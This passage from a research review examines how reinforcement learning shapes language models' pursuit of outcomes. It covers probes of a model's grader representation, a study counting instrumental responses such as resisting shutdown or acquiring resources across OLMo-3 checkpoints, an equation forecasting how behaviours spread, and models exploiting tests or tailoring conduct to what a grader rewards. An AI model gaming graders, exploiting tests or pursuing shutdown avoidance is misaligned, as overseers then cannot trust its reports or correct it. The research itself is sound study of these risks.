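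Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering activations away from the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is similar to the causal test that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban network, but it concerns a representation of the grader rather than a plan.

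### When instrumental behaviour fell

If RL strengthens the pursuit of outcomes, it might also strengthen instrumental behaviour, which means pursuing subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that help with many different ends. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by giving the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In a typical prompt, they asked the model how it would run a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, including any steps that people might not notice straight away. GPT-4o then judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

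| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| Preference training, before RL | 29 | 38.2% |
| RL, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RL, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% came before RL with verifiable rewards began, during a stage that trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The peak is also uncertain, since it rests on one checkpoint that scored nine responses higher than the one before it. The later decline is more convincing because it continues over several checkpoints. Between fine-tuning and the end of RL, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

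A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of responses on average, but only 55% at the peak. Agreement reached 88% at the end of RL, partly because positive judgments had become rare. Two judges who each flagged 12% of responses at random would agree 79% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the direction of the change.

The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, some responses may have ended before the model described what it would do. The model only wrote about these situations and had no tools or chance to act. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that RL may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without changing any underlying goal.

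A version with 32 billion parameters also scored lower after RL, falling from 35.5% to 22.4%, but the researchers tested it only at the beginning and end. It scored higher than the smaller model both times, though with 76 prompts, the difference at the end of RL could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with those for o3. The models, their training and the measurements all differed. OLMo-3 was rewarded for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics, which gave it little reason to seek resources or resist shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues counted instrumental responses under one set of conditions, while Højmark and colleagues measured how much behaviour changed with beliefs about the grader. A reward-seeking model that expects the grader to reward harmless answers would do well on the OLMo-3 prompts, just as the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it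 believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

### Predicting which behaviours spread

Reflection tried to predict such changes before RL starts. Its equation borrows from population genetics, treating a behaviour in a model's responses like a trait in a population:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)). The advantage g is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. The constant κη is the speed of learning in training. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if g is negative, and stays at its starting frequency if g is zero. The factor π(1 − π) makes change slow when almost every response or almost none shows the behaviour, because GRPO then has few contrasting responses to compare.

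If g stays constant, the equation implies that a behaviour with a starting frequency of 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%, and that one starting at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long.

Reflection fitted the constant to one training run and measured the other quantities from a few dozen groups of responses before RL began. A related equation for the reward predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, which means it accounted for about 62% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Pass@k alone had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection reports only that the equation correctly predicted whether they would grow or shrink under different rewards. The developers used these forecasts to reduce faults such as unnecessary formatting.

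The equation describes average change, but a rare behaviour, like the less common route in path-finding, may not appear in the samples. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model could keep trying a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the training text, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups learned to switch. When it was much rarer, RL kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's small probability by a quarter to a half.

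The advantage g also depends on what the grader can detect. During Beam's training, a separate model checked programs that had passed their tests. If it flagged a program as exploiting the tests, the attempt received no credit for correctness. This removed the advantage of the exploits it caught, but not of those it missed.

When two goals produce the same behaviour in training, g is zero between them, so which one the model learns depends on other things, such as what it learned before RL and which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this is why their agent learned to go right.

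### Training conditions tied to stronger pursuit of an outcome

The clearest evidence concerns training that varies enough to separate the intended outcome from its substitutes. In the CoinRun experiments, changing only where the coin appeared during training made agents much better at pursuing it. This result comes from small networks in simple games.

Language models have been found to pursue the grader's approval more strongly after continued RL for capabilities without safety training, as in the o3 run, and after being rewarded for exploiting tests. Rewarding these exploits had a large effect in gpt-oss-120b and a small one in Kimi K2.5. These findings may not generalise to all RL, since OLMo-3's instrumental responses became rarer as training continued.

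None of these studies isolates the effect of model size or shows that a model keeps one fixed objective across tasks. The late o3 checkpoint sought the grader's approval on tasks involving coding style, promises and regulatory reports, but the outcome it worked towards depended on what it believed the grader would reward.
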